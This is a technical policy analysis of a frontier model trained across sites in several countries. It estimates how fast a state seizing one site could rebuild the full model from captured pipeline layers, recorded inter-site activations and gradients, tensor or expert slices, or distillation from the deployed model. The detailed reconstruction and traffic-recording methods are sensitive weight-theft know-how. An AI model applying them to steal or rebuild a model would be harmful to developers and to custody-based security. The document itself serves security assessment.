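The available results give the following range, where a ratio of 1 again means 104 days on one example site.

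| What the state or group has | Ratio | Days on one site | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four shards, with one middle shard missing | About 0.03 | 3 | Calculated from Blagoev and colleagues' training times; assumes that small models are a fair guide |
| Half of the layers, used to train a half-depth model | 0.3 to 0.5 | 31 to 52 | 0.5 measured on GPT-2 models; 0.3 interpolated from Xu and colleagues' results |
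| All layers, captured at different times after transformations | 0.6 to 0.8 | 62 to 83 | Measured by Long and colleagues on a model with 1 billion weights |
| No layers, but growth by copying | 0.74 to 0.8 | 77 to 83 | Estimated from experiments on smaller models |
| A quarter of the layers, frozen, with no saving in text | 0.83 to 0.92 | 87 to 95 | Calculated from the operations in a training step |
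| A quarter of the layers, retrained and combined with growth by copying | 0.6 to 0.8 | 62 to 83 | Assumed |

The last row is the best guess for a state that holds one site, and no experiment has measured it. The upper end is 0.8 because the state should be able to use growth by copying even if its captured layers are useless. The lower end is based on the assumption that the layers save another fifth of the original training, which is generous given how much the head start shrank in Xu and colleagues' tests when only a quarter of the layers survived. The figure is probably near 0.8 for a state at site 4 and somewhat lower for a state at one of the earlier sites.

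On these assumptions, the captured layers save between nothing and 21 days. The machines matter far more, because without them the state couldn't do the remaining 62 to 83 days of work. These ratios could fall if someone found a better way to train the missing layers.

A host with half of the machines is in a much stronger position. Under Forethought's plan, an equal division of the pipeline would give the United States 60 of the 120 layers and enough computing to repeat the whole run in 52 days. If the ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 for half-depth models also applied to the full model, an assumption that favours the host, it could rebuild the missing layers in 16 to 26 days. Even at a ratio of 0.8, it would need only 42 days. A larger site gives a country more of the model and shortens the time it needs to replace the rest. A project that relied on missing layers for protection would therefore have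 to limit the largest host's share of both the machines and the weights.

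## Training replacement layers from recorded traffic between sites

A state that seizes one site of a pipeline may also have a record of what the missing layers computed. During the run, every site after the first receives activations from the layers before it, and every site except the last receives gradients from the layers after it. If the state saved some of this traffic, it can train replacement layers on it, which could bring the excludability ratio well below the 0.6 to 0.8 estimated for captured layers alone.

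### What each site sees

Let h₃₀, h₆₀ and h₉₀ be the activations that leave layers 30, 60 and 90. Site 2 receives h₃₀ from site 1 and sends h₆₀ to site 3. In the backward pass, it receives g₆₀, the gradient of the loss with respect to h₆₀.

Incoming activations are the most valuable part of the recorded traffic, as long as the state knows which text produced them. Each passage paired with its h₃₀ is a training example for replacements of layers 1 to 30. Outgoing activations add nothing, because the state can recompute them with the layers it holds. Returned gradients give weaker information about the later layers.

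| Site | Missing layers with a direct target | Missing layers without one | Does the site know the tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 to 120 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 to 30, if it knows the tokens | 61 to 120 | Not necessarily |
| 3 | 1 to 60, if it knows the tokens | 91 to 120 | Not necessarily |
| 4 | 1 to 90 | None | Yes |

Site 1 needs the tokens as input and site 4 needs them to compute the loss, but the middle sites can work without them. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could use this to protect private data by keeping the first and last layers on its own machines and renting computing for the rest. The paper reports training models of up to 72 billion weights across three data centres, connected by 120 km links that carried only pipeline traffic.

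Withholding the tokens from a middle site is a weak safeguard. The site may already hold them, if it stores the training text and a log of the order in which the run used it. The host state may also be able to infer them from the activations the site receives. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) surveys training in which a client runs the first layers on private data and a server runs the rest, and describes several ways for the server to reconstruct the client's input from the activations.

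Recorded traffic changes which site is the most useful to seize. The host of the last stage receives h₉₀ and knows the text, so it has a direct training target for everything it lacks. A project that expects a distrusted host to record traffic should therefore give it the first stage, although the last stage otherwise looked safest because late layers seem to be a poor starting point for a new model. Dai and colleagues' arrangement would be worse still if a host seized the site with both ends, because it would see the activations on both sides of all the missing layers.

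### The two training objectives

For earlier layers, the state trains a new stack to reproduce the recorded activations. At site 2 the objective is

L_early = average over tokens of ‖ A(x) − h₃₀ ‖²

where x is the text up to and including that token, A is the new stack of layers 1 to 30, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. A perfect score on all text would mean that the new stack does exactly what the missing one did, even if its weights are different.

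For later layers, no recording shows the correct output, so the state falls back on predicting the next token:

L_late = average over tokens of [ −log p(next token) + λ ‖ g − g₆₀ ‖² ]

Here p is the probability the new layers 61 to 120 assign to the actual next token, g is the gradient they send back, g₆₀ is the recorded gradient, and λ sets how much weight the gradients get. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

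The gradient term helps because two candidate stacks can make the same prediction but respond differently to a small change in h₆₀, and the recorded gradient shows how the real layers responded. This evidence is still limited, because gradients fully reveal a single linear layer but not a deeper network, according to *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023). Matching gradients also takes more compute per training step. For site 1, which has no direct targets, a recording therefore improves little on ordinary retraining.

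### Why direct targets should need less data

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the next token carries at most 17 bits of information, and part of that is chance because most sentences could have continued in several ways. A recorded h₃₀ contains 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits, and the same weights and text always produce the same numbers. Many of these numbers are redundant, but h₃₀ still carries far more information than the next token. Ten billion recorded tokens would give site 4 about 550 target numbers for every missing weight, whereas next-token training on the same text would give it one token for every 30 missing weights.

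Direct targets also let the state train the missing blocks separately. At Site 2, it can train layers 1 to 30 without running any of the others, using a quarter of the compute of a full training step. Without a recording, it would have to run all the other layers as well and pass gradients back through them.

However, replacement layers trained on a recording can learn only how the missing layers processed the recorded text. Ten billion tokens are 1/1,500 of the run's text. If those tokens never mention a particular chemical compound, the replacement layers will learn little of what the missing layers encode about it.

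### Evidence from replacing parts of a model

The most encouraging measurements come from Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), who in *RADLADS* replaced the attention in every layer of several open Qwen models with a mechanism that needs less compute. They first trained each replacement on 100 million tokens to reproduce the output of the attention it replaced, then trained the whole model to imitate the original's predictions. Both steps together took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the original training text. One converted model with 7 billion weights kept 92% of the original's above-chance score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An older method without the first step used 100 billion tokens and kept 22%.

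Direct targets explain only part of that gap. LoLCATs, another method in Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, also matched intermediate results but scored below chance on MMLU. Goldstein and colleagues chose a better replacement mechanism and initialized it with the old attention weights. They also kept each layer's feed-forward parts, which contain about two thirds of a typical layer's weights and, they believe, most of the model's knowledge. A state that is missing whole layers doesn't have these parts, and it has only one target after 30, 60 or 90 layers instead of one in every layer.

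*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) comes closer to the case of missing early layers. It describes converting Llama 3.2 3B to read text one byte at a time, which requires new input layers. Training the converted model only to imitate the original, on 20 billion bytes of text, gave a score of 31.2 on one language benchmark. Using the first half of that text to train the new input layers to match the original's embeddings raised the score to 70.7. But an embedding is a much simpler target than h₃₀, because the main layers have not yet processed it.

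The evidence is less favourable for models that start entirely from random weights. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models of 123 and 735 million weights on up to 168 billion tokens, using a teacher of 3.4 billion weights. They trained some models to match the teacher's middle layer and then its predictions, and others to match only its predictions. With equal computing, matching the middle layer first slightly improved perplexity on the training corpus but did not consistently improve results on other tests.

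The state's problem is easier in one respect, because its replacement has the same width as the original and feeds into captured layers already trained to use h₃₀. Guigon and colleagues' models were narrower than the teacher, so they needed a translation layer, and their later layers were new. But the result is still a serious warning for a state holding site 4, which would have to train 90 new layers from scratch. The teacher's predictions, which Guigon and colleagues used for comparison, also contain much more information than the plain next tokens available to a state without the finished model.

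Small errors in the match can also make the model's predictions much worse. *Latent Flow Transformer* (2025) reports a test on a 24-layer model in which skipping one layer gave a normalised squared error of 0.18 in the activations and a perplexity of 11.4. Skipping three layers raised the error to only 0.31 but doubled the perplexity to 22.6. A state would therefore need to train all the layers together after matching, as Goldstein and colleagues did.

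### Bridging a gap with a linear map

If the state has activations from both sides of a gap, it can get a rough replacement with almost no training. The method in *Ghosted Layers* replaces a block of removed layers with a single table of numbers W, chosen to minimise

‖ X_before W − X_after ‖²

where X_before and X_after contain the intact model's activations on either side of the block, with one row per token. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line through points, so a computer can solve it directly.

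Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar map in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, folding it into the weights of the last layer before the gap. They tested about 53,000 combinations of removed layers in four models and found that without a repair, removing one continuous block was often close to the worst choice. With a repair, it was close to the best, because one map could stand in for the layers' combined effect. This is bad for the partners, because a pipeline divides the model into continuous blocks.

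| Model | Layers replaced | Perplexity, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 32 | 6.2, 21.4 | 67.8%, 60.0% | *Ghosted Layers* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 6.2, 55.0 | 67.8%, 53.9% | *Ghosted Layers* |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | Not given here | 71.2%, 43.6% | *Ghosted Layers* |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 of 32 | 13.7, 22.6 | 72.4%, 55.4% | Su and colleagues |
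| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12 of 32 | 13.7, 34.4 | 72.4%, 49.0% | Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 | 10.1, 13.3 | 72.8%, 64.9% | Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 64 | 10.1, 16.0 | 72.8%, 57.9% | Su and colleagues |

The two papers use different tests and text lengths, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The map clearly helps a lot, since removing the seven Llama layers without it raised perplexity to 2,301. But the repaired models are much worse than the originals, and averages can hide the damage. When Su and colleagues chose which layers to remove by their effect on ordinary text, repaired versions of Llama and Qwen3-14B fell to about chance on MMLU. In both papers, the researchers also chose which layers to remove, which a state can't do.

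More data would not fix this, because a linear map is too simple to reproduce what many layers compute. *Ghosted Layers* fitted its map on 65,536 tokens, and using four times as many did not change accuracy.

A single host in the example run can't use the method. It has no recorded output from the missing layers after its own, and the missing layers before its own include the beginning of the model, which Su and colleagues' method can't repair. A linear map handles each token separately, so it can work with h₃₀, which already contains information from the surrounding words, but not with a bare token.

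Two hosts working together can do better. Sites 2 and 4 hold half the model and have a separate direct target for each missing quarter. They can train a replacement for shard C from its input, h₆₀, and its output, h₉₀, and a replacement for shard A from the tokens and h₃₀. Sites 1 and 2 also hold half the model, but they have no direct target for any of the other half.

### How much traffic there is to record

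Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026), in *GeoTrain*, calculate the traffic across a pipeline border as

bytes per number × tokens × width

in each direction, since the gradients are as large as the activations. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the same formula, doubled to count both. At the example run's 33 kilobytes per token, recordings would reach these sizes:

| Recording | Time in the run | Size in one direction |
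|---|---|---|
| One training step (16 million tokens) | 2.4 seconds | 0.5 TB |
| 10 billion tokens | 25 minutes | 330 TB |
| 150 billion tokens | 6 hours | 4,900 TB |
| The whole run | 26 days | 490,000 TB |

Recording all the traffic would be a large but conceivable undertaking. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 TB of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying what happens inside its open Gemma models. The traffic for ten billion tokens would fit on about a dozen large hard disks.

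Preparation matters much more for recording traffic than for capturing weights. A state with months of covert access could save a sample of the traffic with the matching tokens. A state that seizes the site suddenly gets only what is in memory, logs or exported debugging files. Memory might hold up to one step of border traffic, about a millionth of the run's total. That is far too little to train 30 layers but enough to fit a linear map, which would need about 260,000 tokens at this width if the requirement grows in proportion to width.

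In the Agora run, which Avraham and colleagues describe, programs called trainers carried activations between stages and kept a copy at each boundary until the backward pass. The trainers held no weights, but they had the tokens and the activations on both sides of every middle stage. If a multinational project copied this design, whoever ran the trainers could record targets for training replacements for the whole model, and a host would gain far more from a trainer on its territory than from the traffic entering and leaving its own stage.

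### Compression can help the recorder

Compression reduces the traffic, but it doesn't necessarily make a recording less useful for training replacement layers. *TAH-QUANT* (2025) describes rounding activations to a few bits before sending them over slow links. At 4 bits per number, 10 billion tokens would take 82 TB instead of 330 TB. The training targets would be slightly less accurate, which matters because later layers can be very sensitive to errors.

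Agora compresses the traffic between sites a hundredfold by confining what its model's layers add to a small set of directions. About 51 numbers per token then describe the changes in a list of 5,120, and the receiver can rebuild the full list exactly. In the example run, the same rate would shrink a 10-billion-token recording to 3.3 TB, which would fit on one disk. Each token would then provide about 160 independent numbers instead of 16,384, so the state might need to record more tokens.

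To rebuild the compressed activations, the receiver adds back a fixed list of numbers for each token, so it must know what the tokens are. A project that adopted this compression to make long-distance links affordable would therefore be giving sites 2 and 3 the text, the one thing they might otherwise lack.

Another method, AQ-SGD, sends only the change in a passage's activations since the run last used that passage. According to *Clapping* (2025), this requires storing the activations for every training sample, so even an unprepared state would obtain a large recording. A frontier run is unlikely to use AQ-SGD, because the method depends on going through the same text many times, and large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

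### How long a recording stays useful

Recorded activations depend on the weights that produced them, and those weights keep changing during training. Replacement layers trained on recordings from the first week would imitate an unfinished model. Recordings from the last day should be much better, because weights change slowly towards the end, but the state still needs to pair them with a copy of its own shard from about the same time.

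Gradients go out of date faster. Avraham and colleagues found that training slowed when one copy of a stage ran the forward pass and a slightly different copy ran the backward pass, because the returned gradient no longer matched the weights. Their trainers therefore ran each batch's backward pass on the same machines as its forward pass.

The changing border transformations that Long and colleagues propose would also make recordings from different times hard to combine. If the transformations changed every four minutes, each consistent stretch of recording would contain 1.6 billion tokens, or about 52 TB. This defense works best against an outsider who sees the border only occasionally. A permanent host takes part in every change at its own border, and its partners could not easily check that it had deleted the old transformations.

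After the seizure, the other sites stop sending traffic. The state can reuse what it recorded, but it can't run new text through the missing layers. It therefore has to decide before the seizure how much traffic to save and which subjects that traffic should cover.

### How much training a recording could save

Training the replacement layers would take hours, but how well they would work is unknown. With ten passes over a 10-billion-token recording, training layers 1 to 30 at site 2 would take about four hours, and training layers 1 to 90 at site 4 would take about 12 hours.

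At site 4, matching takes three quarters as much compute per token as the original run. It would take less than a day if it needed 1% as many tokens as that run, and about eight days if it needed 10%. The whole model would then need further training, and Guigon and colleagues' results suggest that this could be substantial. With a good recording, a plausible ratio for site 4 is 0.1 to 0.5, or 10 to 52 days, but no published experiment has rebuilt three quarters of a large language model in this way.

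Sites 2 and 3 would both benefit. If site 2 rebuilt layers 1 to 30 well, its host would have the first half of the model but would still need to train the second half on next-token prediction. Site 3 would lack only the last quarter, which may be the easiest part to retrain. Site 1 would stay near its earlier range of 0.6 to 0.8.

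## Slices of every layer, and subsets of experts

If the run uses pipeline parallelism, the state gets some complete layers and none of the others. With tensor or expert parallelism, it would get part of every layer. With only those parts, it would compute most layers incorrectly, starting with the first.

### A quarter of every sum

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part consists of heads, which work independently of one another. The feed-forward part consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming list and uses it to adjust the outgoing one. In its simplest form, the feed-forward part turns an input x into y = f(xA)B, where A and B are tables of weights and f acts on each neuron separately. Because f never mixes neurons, engineers can cut A into blocks of columns and B into matching blocks of rows, and add up the results:

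y = Σₖ f(xAₖ)Bₖ = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂ + f(xA₃)B₃ + f(xA₄)B₄

Each of the four sites computes one term. Attention divides the same way, by heads. If each layer of the example model has 128 heads and 53,248 neurons, each site holds 32 heads and 13,312 neurons per layer.

Every term is a full-length list of 16,384 numbers, so the state gets a distorted version of the whole output. Suppose the four terms for one position in the list are 5, −3, 4 and −2. The correct value is their sum, 4, but site 1 alone gives 5 and site 2 alone gives −3. If the four terms are equally long and at right angles to one another, a single term differs from the true sum by 87% of the sum's length, and rescaling the term doesn't reduce the error.

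The second layer then receives x plus one term instead of x plus four terms. The heads and neurons that the state holds there therefore work from the wrong input, and the same happens in the 118 layers that follow. By contrast, a state that seizes site 1 of a pipeline can compute the output of layer 30 exactly for any text.

Each site normally holds complete copies of a few small parts of the model, such as the normalisation weights, which rescale the list before each part of a layer. These weights come to about 4 million numbers, or 0.001% of the model. Some designs also copy the embedding table to every site, but large runs usually divide it by vocabulary, which would leave the state with entries for only a quarter of the tokens.

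### Chosen parts and arbitrary parts

The closest experiments are in width pruning, where researchers remove heads and neurons from a trained model and then retrain it. They normally remove the parts that matter least, whereas the state gets whichever quarter the project assigned to its site.

Random removal does far more damage than selective removal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports a test that removed as many attention heads at random as a selective method had removed. The perplexity of GPT-2-XL went from 10.08 to 146.82, while two Pythia models ended at 18.30 and 17.20. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar test on neurons. With 25% of the neurons removed, models scored between 5 and 42 points lower under random removal than under selective removal. On two coding tests and a maths test, Qwen3 kept 81% to 95% under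 selective removal and at most 0.61% under random removal. A state with a tensor slice would lack 75% of both the neurons and the heads, so its model would almost certainly produce nonsense until it was retrained.

Retraining helps a great deal. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found that it recovered much of the lost accuracy in maths and coding models, especially after heavy pruning. The more useful measurement for the state is how much training the surviving parts save. In the experiments that compared inherited layers with random weights, Xu and colleagues also halved their 8-billion-weight model by width:

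| What the half-size model inherited | Perplexity after 50 billion tokens | Same shape from random weights, 50 billion tokens | Same shape from random weights, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 32 layers | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| All 32 layers, with shorter lists and fewer neurons | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| All 32 layers, with fewer heads and neurons | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |

The model in the last row is closest to a tensor slice, because the lists keep their full length and every layer loses some heads and neurons. It did better after 50 billion tokens than its randomly initialised counterpart did after 250 billion, so the inherited parts reduced the training needed to less than 0.2 of the normal amount. A similar estimate for inheriting half the layers was 0.3. For a given number of weights, a slice through the whole model may therefore be a better starting point than a block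 of complete layers.

The state's slice would be less useful than this, because Xu and colleagues kept half of the weights and chose which half. As with whole layers, the advantage shrank when they removed more of the weights.

Width pruning at production quality also takes a long retraining run. According to *UniComp* (2026), Nvidia's Minitron recipe used 100 billion tokens to adapt the original model to the new training text, plus the 94 billion for imitation. *UniComp* estimates 120 hours for the width-pruned version and 140 for the version with fewer layers, because the narrower model learns faster.

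To rebuild the full model, the state could add new heads and neurons whose output weights start at zero, so that they don't disturb the captured ones at first. It could also fill each layer with four copies of its slice and let training make the copies differ. A plausible excludability ratio is 0.5 to 0.8, or 52 to 83 days on one example site. The upper end is the same as for captured layers, for the same reason. The lower end is a guess based on the larger head start in the width experiments.

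### What every site holds in a mixture-of-experts model

The example model has no experts, so a better illustration is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Most of its layers have 256 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token. The router holds one row of weights per expert, scores the token against every row and selects the highest scores. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) writes the layer's output as

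y(x) = Σ gⱼ(x) Eⱼ(x), summed over the selected experts

where Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives it. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, add a shared expert that processes every token.

Every token also passes through the attention, the router and the normalisation steps, so a project that spread the experts over four countries would normally put a complete copy of these, and of any shared expert, at every site. In DeepSeek-R1, these components make up less than 3% of the weights. A state with 64 of the 256 experts in each layer would hold about 27% of the model, including all of its attention weights.

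### How often the right experts are present

If the router chose uniformly at random, an average of 2 of a token's 8 experts would be at the seized site. The chance that all 8 are there is

(64 × 63 × … × 57) / (256 × 255 × … × 249) ≈ 1 in 93,000

For about 10% of tokens, the seized site would hold none of the experts needed at a given layer, and for 11% it would hold at least half. Each token has to pass through 58 such layers, so practically no token could be processed using only the experts at that site.

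The state could skip the missing experts, or delete their rows from the router so that it picks the best 8 of the 64 available. Deleting the rows means the layer always has 8 experts, but most are poor substitutes. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) shows that when one expert is replaced this way, the main component of the error is the difference between the missing expert's weighted output and its replacement's. Losing an expert therefore increases the error most when the router gave it a high weight and its output was large.

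Real routing isn't uniform, because different subjects rely on different experts, even though training usually balances the total load between them. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by their router weights on maths, science and coding problems. The top 16 in each layer hardly overlapped between subjects. Removing the experts that ranked in the top 128 only for science lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 70.9% to 59.1%, while maths and coding scores changed by about two points. A state could happen to hold most of the experts for one subject and few for another, and the project could influence this by choosing where to put the experts.

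A handful of experts matter far more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts with extremely large outputs, which later attention layers depend on. Removing 10 such experts out of 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1 cut its average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing 10 at random left it at 75.5%. A model can therefore usually tolerate a few failed experts, unless they include the ones with these extremely large outputs.

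Qwen3-30B has three such experts, one in each of three early layers. A random quarter of the experts in every layer would include all three in 1.6% of cases and none in 42%. The same experts stand out whatever text the model processes, so a project could find them and keep them away from a host it distrusted. It is unclear whether a state could train replacements quickly, because Su, Li and colleagues did not retrain the damaged models.

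### Experiments that remove experts

Dong and colleagues tested almost exactly the state's case. They kept 64 or 128 of the 256 experts per layer in two DeepSeek models, without retraining, and averaged the scores on eight tests:

| Model | Experts kept per layer | Random choice | Best selective choice | All 256 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 17.4% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 67.2% |
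| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 128 | 21.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 64 | 3.5% | 49.2% | 54.1% |

With 64 randomly chosen experts, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth it scored 26%, about the same as guessing among four answers. The figures for selected experts are for models that keep a different set for each subject. Dong and colleagues chose each set by running the complete model on 25 examples from that subject, which a state with only a quarter of the experts can't do.

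How well a subset works also depends on which experts happen to be in it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, repeated random removal six times on two smaller models. With 75% of the experts kept, one model's perplexity ranged from 10.7 to 31.6. With 25% kept, perplexity averaged several hundred for both models, and accuracy on six simple tests was about 40%, barely above chance. Their own selection method reached only 45%, so even a careful choice of which 25% to keep doesn't produce a usable small model without retraining.

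The most favourable results come from Lasby and colleagues' method, REAP. It scores each expert by

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that the router sends to expert j

and removes those with the lowest scores. With half of its experts gone, the trillion-weight model Kimi-K2 scored 62.4% on coding tests, compared with 63.1% for the original. When Lasby and colleagues instead kept the half that the router used most often, the score was 5.6%. REAP's success was also limited to the kind of text used to choose the experts: several models scored zero on coding when the choice was based on general web pages, and even with a suitable choice Kimi-K2 dropped from 78% to 64% on multiple-choice questions. These results show that a model contains a good half for a given purpose. They say little about a quarter that nobody selected.

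### Filling the gaps

Retraining makes an arbitrary choice of experts much less damaging, at least when fewer are lost. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports removing experts at random from two models and then briefly training small additions to their attention layers. The models kept about 95% and 92% of their original performance with a quarter of the experts removed, and 84% and 79% with half removed. These tests were broader and mostly easier than Dong and colleagues', which included competition maths and long programming tasks.

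The state would already have the parts that such retraining adjusts. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) left the surviving experts unchanged and restored most of the lost coding ability by training only the router, attention and shared expert. But the training answers came from the complete model, so a state without access to that model would have to train on ordinary text.

Further training on ordinary text can restore some of the accuracy a model loses when it is cut down. *MoNE* (2025) describes compressing a model's experts by 25% and then training it on 2 billion tokens of its original training text. One pruned version regained 14 points of accuracy this way. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut an 80-billion-weight Qwen model to 23 billion by removing a quarter of the layers, shortening the lists of numbers and merging 512 experts per layer into 256. After 120 billion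 tokens of ordinary training, the smaller model averaged 70.0% on eight tests, compared with 82.7% for the original. A randomly initialised model of the same shape reached 61.7%, even with the added help of learning from the original's predictions.

Tang and colleagues also compared nine ways of removing or merging experts in a smaller model. After 400 billion tokens of retraining, all nine scored within about one point of one another on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. They didn't test choosing experts at random, but the result suggests that the choice of experts matters much less after long retraining than before it.

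To restore the original size, the state has to replace 192 missing experts in each layer. The captured router helps because it has a row for every expert, including the missing ones. For each missing expert, the state could copy the expert it holds with the most similar row, then train the copy on the tokens that the router sends it. A copy would be a crude start, because Lasby and colleagues found that experts in the same layer differ from one another much more than a model's experts change during fine-tuning.

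Averaging several held experts would probably be worse. The original router can change the relative weights of two experts for every token, but averaging the experts fixes their proportions. Lasby and colleagues show that this causes an error whenever the two experts differ and their proportions vary. When they merged away half the experts in Qwen3-30B, its coding score fell from 56% to between 36% and 40%. Removing half with REAP left it at 54%. The usual reason for merging is to save memory, and the state has no shortage of it.

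A reasonable guess for the ratio is 0.4 to 0.8, or 42 to 83 days on one example site if the model took as much computing to train as the example model. The state starts with all of the attention weights and a complete router, so it should do somewhat better than with an equal number of weights in complete layers. No experiment has restored such a model to its full size and measured how much computing that takes.

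### Recordings are more valuable than in a pipeline

Both divisions would give a prepared state much better training targets than a pipeline does. With tensor slices, every site receives the full sum after each part of every layer. A host that recorded these sums could subtract its own term to get the combined output of the missing slices for a known input. It would then have to imitate only one layer of neurons or one set of attention heads at a time, instead of a stack of 30 layers.

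The sums for a single training step of 16 million tokens would take up about 126 TB and contain more than 100 target numbers for each missing feed-forward weight. The state would still want a larger and more varied sample, since Goldstein and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the attention parts alone.

When the experts are divided among sites, each site runs attention on its own share of the text, sends tokens to experts abroad and receives their outputs. A host could record pairs of inputs and outputs for the missing experts, unless the other sites combined their experts' outputs before returning them. Even a combined output would be a useful target for adjusting the experts the host holds. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes adjusting the experts left after pruning so that together they reproduce the original layer's output,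 which avoids expensive retraining of the full model.

With a good recording, the ratio might fall to between 0.05 and 0.3, or 5 to 31 days, for either division. This range is an estimate based on the number and quality of the targets. Small errors in 120 rebuilt layers could add up and require more retraining than the range allows.

### Whether a project would divide a model this way

Tensor slices are very unlikely to span countries. Delays already rule this out for most purposes, and keeping the example run at full speed would require at least 400 terabits a second at each site for the sums, about 240 times the traffic across a pipeline border. A project that accepted a very slow run for the sake of custody would also give every host the best possible recordings.

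Dividing the experts is only slightly more practical. If routing were uniform, a token in a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be sent to experts at an average of 2.7 other sites per layer. Over 58 layers, that is about 160 transfers abroad and 160 back, whereas in a pipeline the token crosses each border once in the forward pass.

Developers can reduce the traffic by restricting the router. Avraham and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's designers limited how many groups of machines each token could be sent to, because some of their links were slow. A multinational project could do the same with countries, but this would weaken the protection gained by dividing the experts. If each token could use experts at only two of the four sites, the chance that the seized site held all 8 of a token's experts would rise from 1 in 93,000 to about 1 in 650 at each layer. If each token had to stay at one site,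 the seized site would have everything needed to process a quarter of all tokens.

The project could instead run a mixture-of-experts model as a pipeline, with each country holding every expert for its own layers. A state that seized a site would then get the site's layers in full and none of the others.

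## Combining captured weights with access to the finished model

A seizure need not end the project. If the partners restore the lost shard from backups, finish the run and deploy the model, the state can query it as an ordinary customer, through intermediaries, or as a member that still has access. The state can then use the answers as training examples, together with the layers it seized, to copy the model.

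### What queries achieve without captured weights

Distillation through a public interface works much like ordinary training. The state collects questions and the model's answers, then trains its own model to predict each answer token by token. A text answer carries no more information per token than any other text. An interface that also returned the probability of every possible token would give the state far more information per token.

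The best-known accusation of large-scale distillation is in NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (September 2026). The three US security agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from US models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. For example, they say Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has made development much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained this way.

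The agencies don't estimate how much computing distillation saved. They also date DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In it, an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also says that distillation could undercut US controls on advanced chips, which assumes that training on another model's answers can replace some of the computing.

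Queries to the finished model probably can't replace most of the original training. Ten billion tokens of answers, a tiny fraction of the 15 trillion tokens in the example run, would cost $100,000 at an assumed $10 per million, and one site could train the full-size model on them in an hour and 40 minutes. Buying all 15 trillion at that price would cost $150 million, three times the assumed cost of the run. Queries are therefore a cheap way to teach an already trained model to reason through problems, write software or act as an agent, which are among the skills the agencies list, but an expensive way to teach a model everything it normally learns from ordinary text. A state without captured weights would still have to train a base model or start from a public one.

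### Rebuilding a hidden block from answers

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the state's problem. They wanted to let companies install a commercial model on their own machines and adapt it, but not copy it. The vendor would lock some layers inside protected hardware and leave the rest readable.

To test this, Huang and colleagues took the role of an attacker who knows the architecture and all the readable weights, and who can query the complete model. The attacker replaces the locked block with a randomly initialised one and trains on about 51,000 queries, half of them exam questions and half general instructions. They tried three kinds of training:

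- FT-all trains every layer, including the known ones, to reproduce the complete model's answers.
- FT-closed uses the same answers but trains only the replacement block, keeping the known layers fixed.
- SEM trains the replacement to reproduce the locked block's own output, without using the known layers at all.

They divided each copy's score by the original's and averaged the result over 16 benchmarks. With FT-all, four of their five models gave these averages:

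| What the attacker lacks | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| The first layer or first two layers | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| Everything after the first six layers | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Everything | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

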